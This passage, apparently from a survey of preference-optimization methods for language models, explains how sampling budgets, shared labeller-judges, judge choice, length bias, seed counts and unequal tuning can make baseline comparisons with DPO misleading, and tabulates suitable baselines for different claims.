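The number of answers sampled per prompt can decide a comparison by itself. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 prompts correctly 10% of the time, and a method can learn only from prompts with both a correct and a wrong answer. Two answers per prompt produce about 180 usable prompts, and eight produce about 570. A new method that learns 20% less than DPO from each usable prompt could therefore still outperform it if the new method used eight answers per prompt and DPO used two.

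| Answers per prompt | DPO's progress | New method's progress | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for both | 180 | 144 | DPO |
| 8 for both | 570 | 456 | DPO |
| 2 for DPO, 8 for the new method | 180 | 456 | New method |

With unequal sampling, the worse method appears to be two and a half times as good.

Another option is to give both methods the same total number of answers, but then they may use different numbers of prompts. With 8,000 answers, DPO could generate two for each of 4,000 prompts, which would yield 720 usable prompts, compared with 570 from eight answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Whether this is fair depends on how easy it is to get new prompts, so experimenters should report the numbers of prompts, answers and labels separately.

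### How a baseline can mislead

**The labeller as judge.** Zhang and colleagues' main test uses the same model to label preferences and judge the results, as GSHF's 3B experiment did, so a method can also score higher by copying that model's biases. This suits their question of how well each method recovers a known reward from limited labels, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the results. Jia's benchmarks avoid the problem. The win rates reported by He and colleagues come from a separate judge, but their reward-KL curves use the labeller's rewards.

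Even with a separate judge, results can depend on which judge is used. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, switching the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4o lowered online DPO's AlpacaEval score by 23 points and reversed the ranking of online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard.

Beating the starting model can also be easy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the preference probabilities for distillation came from a prompted language model that picked the right answer only 52% of the time. The trained policy still beat the starting model in 70% of comparisons.

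A method that allows larger movements can gain more from a labeller's or judge's preference for long answers. He et al. found that lowering $\omega$ raised both performance and length, and they did not correct for length on their three main tasks. But on MT-Bench, DAR scored higher than GRPO with answers that were 13% shorter, so length does not explain that result. Lanchantin et al. guard against the effect by choosing checkpoints by length-adjusted reward.

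A small lead over a baseline is unreliable when each method is trained with too few seeds. Suppose repeated runs of a method differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run of each method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a two-point lead means little. It takes five runs of each for a two-point lead to exceed two standard errors. The variation can be much larger. For PPO on summaries with Qwen2.5 7B, He et al. report 60.7% with a spread of 5.8 points. Sampling many answers from one trained model does not replace repeated training, because it shows only how precisely that model has been scored.

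**Unequal tuning.** Trying many settings also produces lucky results. If 20 equally good settings each get one run, with the same standard deviation of 1.5, the best will on average look 2.8 points better than it is. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this advantage, but it doesn't help a baseline whose settings were wrong for the task.

For their larger offline test, Zhang and colleagues took baseline scores from a 2024 paper by Meng and colleagues. With Mistral 7B, distillation scored 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction. That is 1.0 point above the strongest baseline in their table, an earlier distillation method at 16.6%. They report the lead over the strongest baseline as 2.5 points, but that is the lead over DPO, which scored 15.1%. Either lead could also reflect differences in training or judging between the two papers.

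### Choosing a baseline for the claim

A fair baseline has the same starting model, label quality and number of tuning runs as the new method. Beyond that, the right baseline depends on what the paper claims.

| Claim | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| An exploring policy finds better answers | The same update and labeller, with both answers from the current policy |
| A new loss learns more from each pair | DPO on exactly the same pairs, with its own tuned $\beta$ and learning rate |
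| A changing reference policy helps | Iterative DPO with a fixed reference at several smaller values of $\beta$, and with resets |
| A method needs fewer labels | Iterative DPO at several label budgets, with the same labeller |
| Generating new answers is unnecessary | Iterative DPO stopped after the same training time, and a second run continued until it stops improving |
| Reinforcement learning beats learning from pairs | Online DPO with pairs built from the same groups of answers and the same scores |

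Offline DPO is a suitable baseline for a new offline method but too weak for an online one, because beating it may only confirm that training on newly sampled answers helps.

Jia's ablation without the exploring policy is close to the comparison in the first row of the table, and the experiment by Lanchantin et al. is close to the one in the last row. He et al. left DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, so the third comparison is still missing for DAR. Zhang et al. report enough timing data to estimate the first half of the fifth row, but they stopped iterative DPO after a round that had added 11 points.
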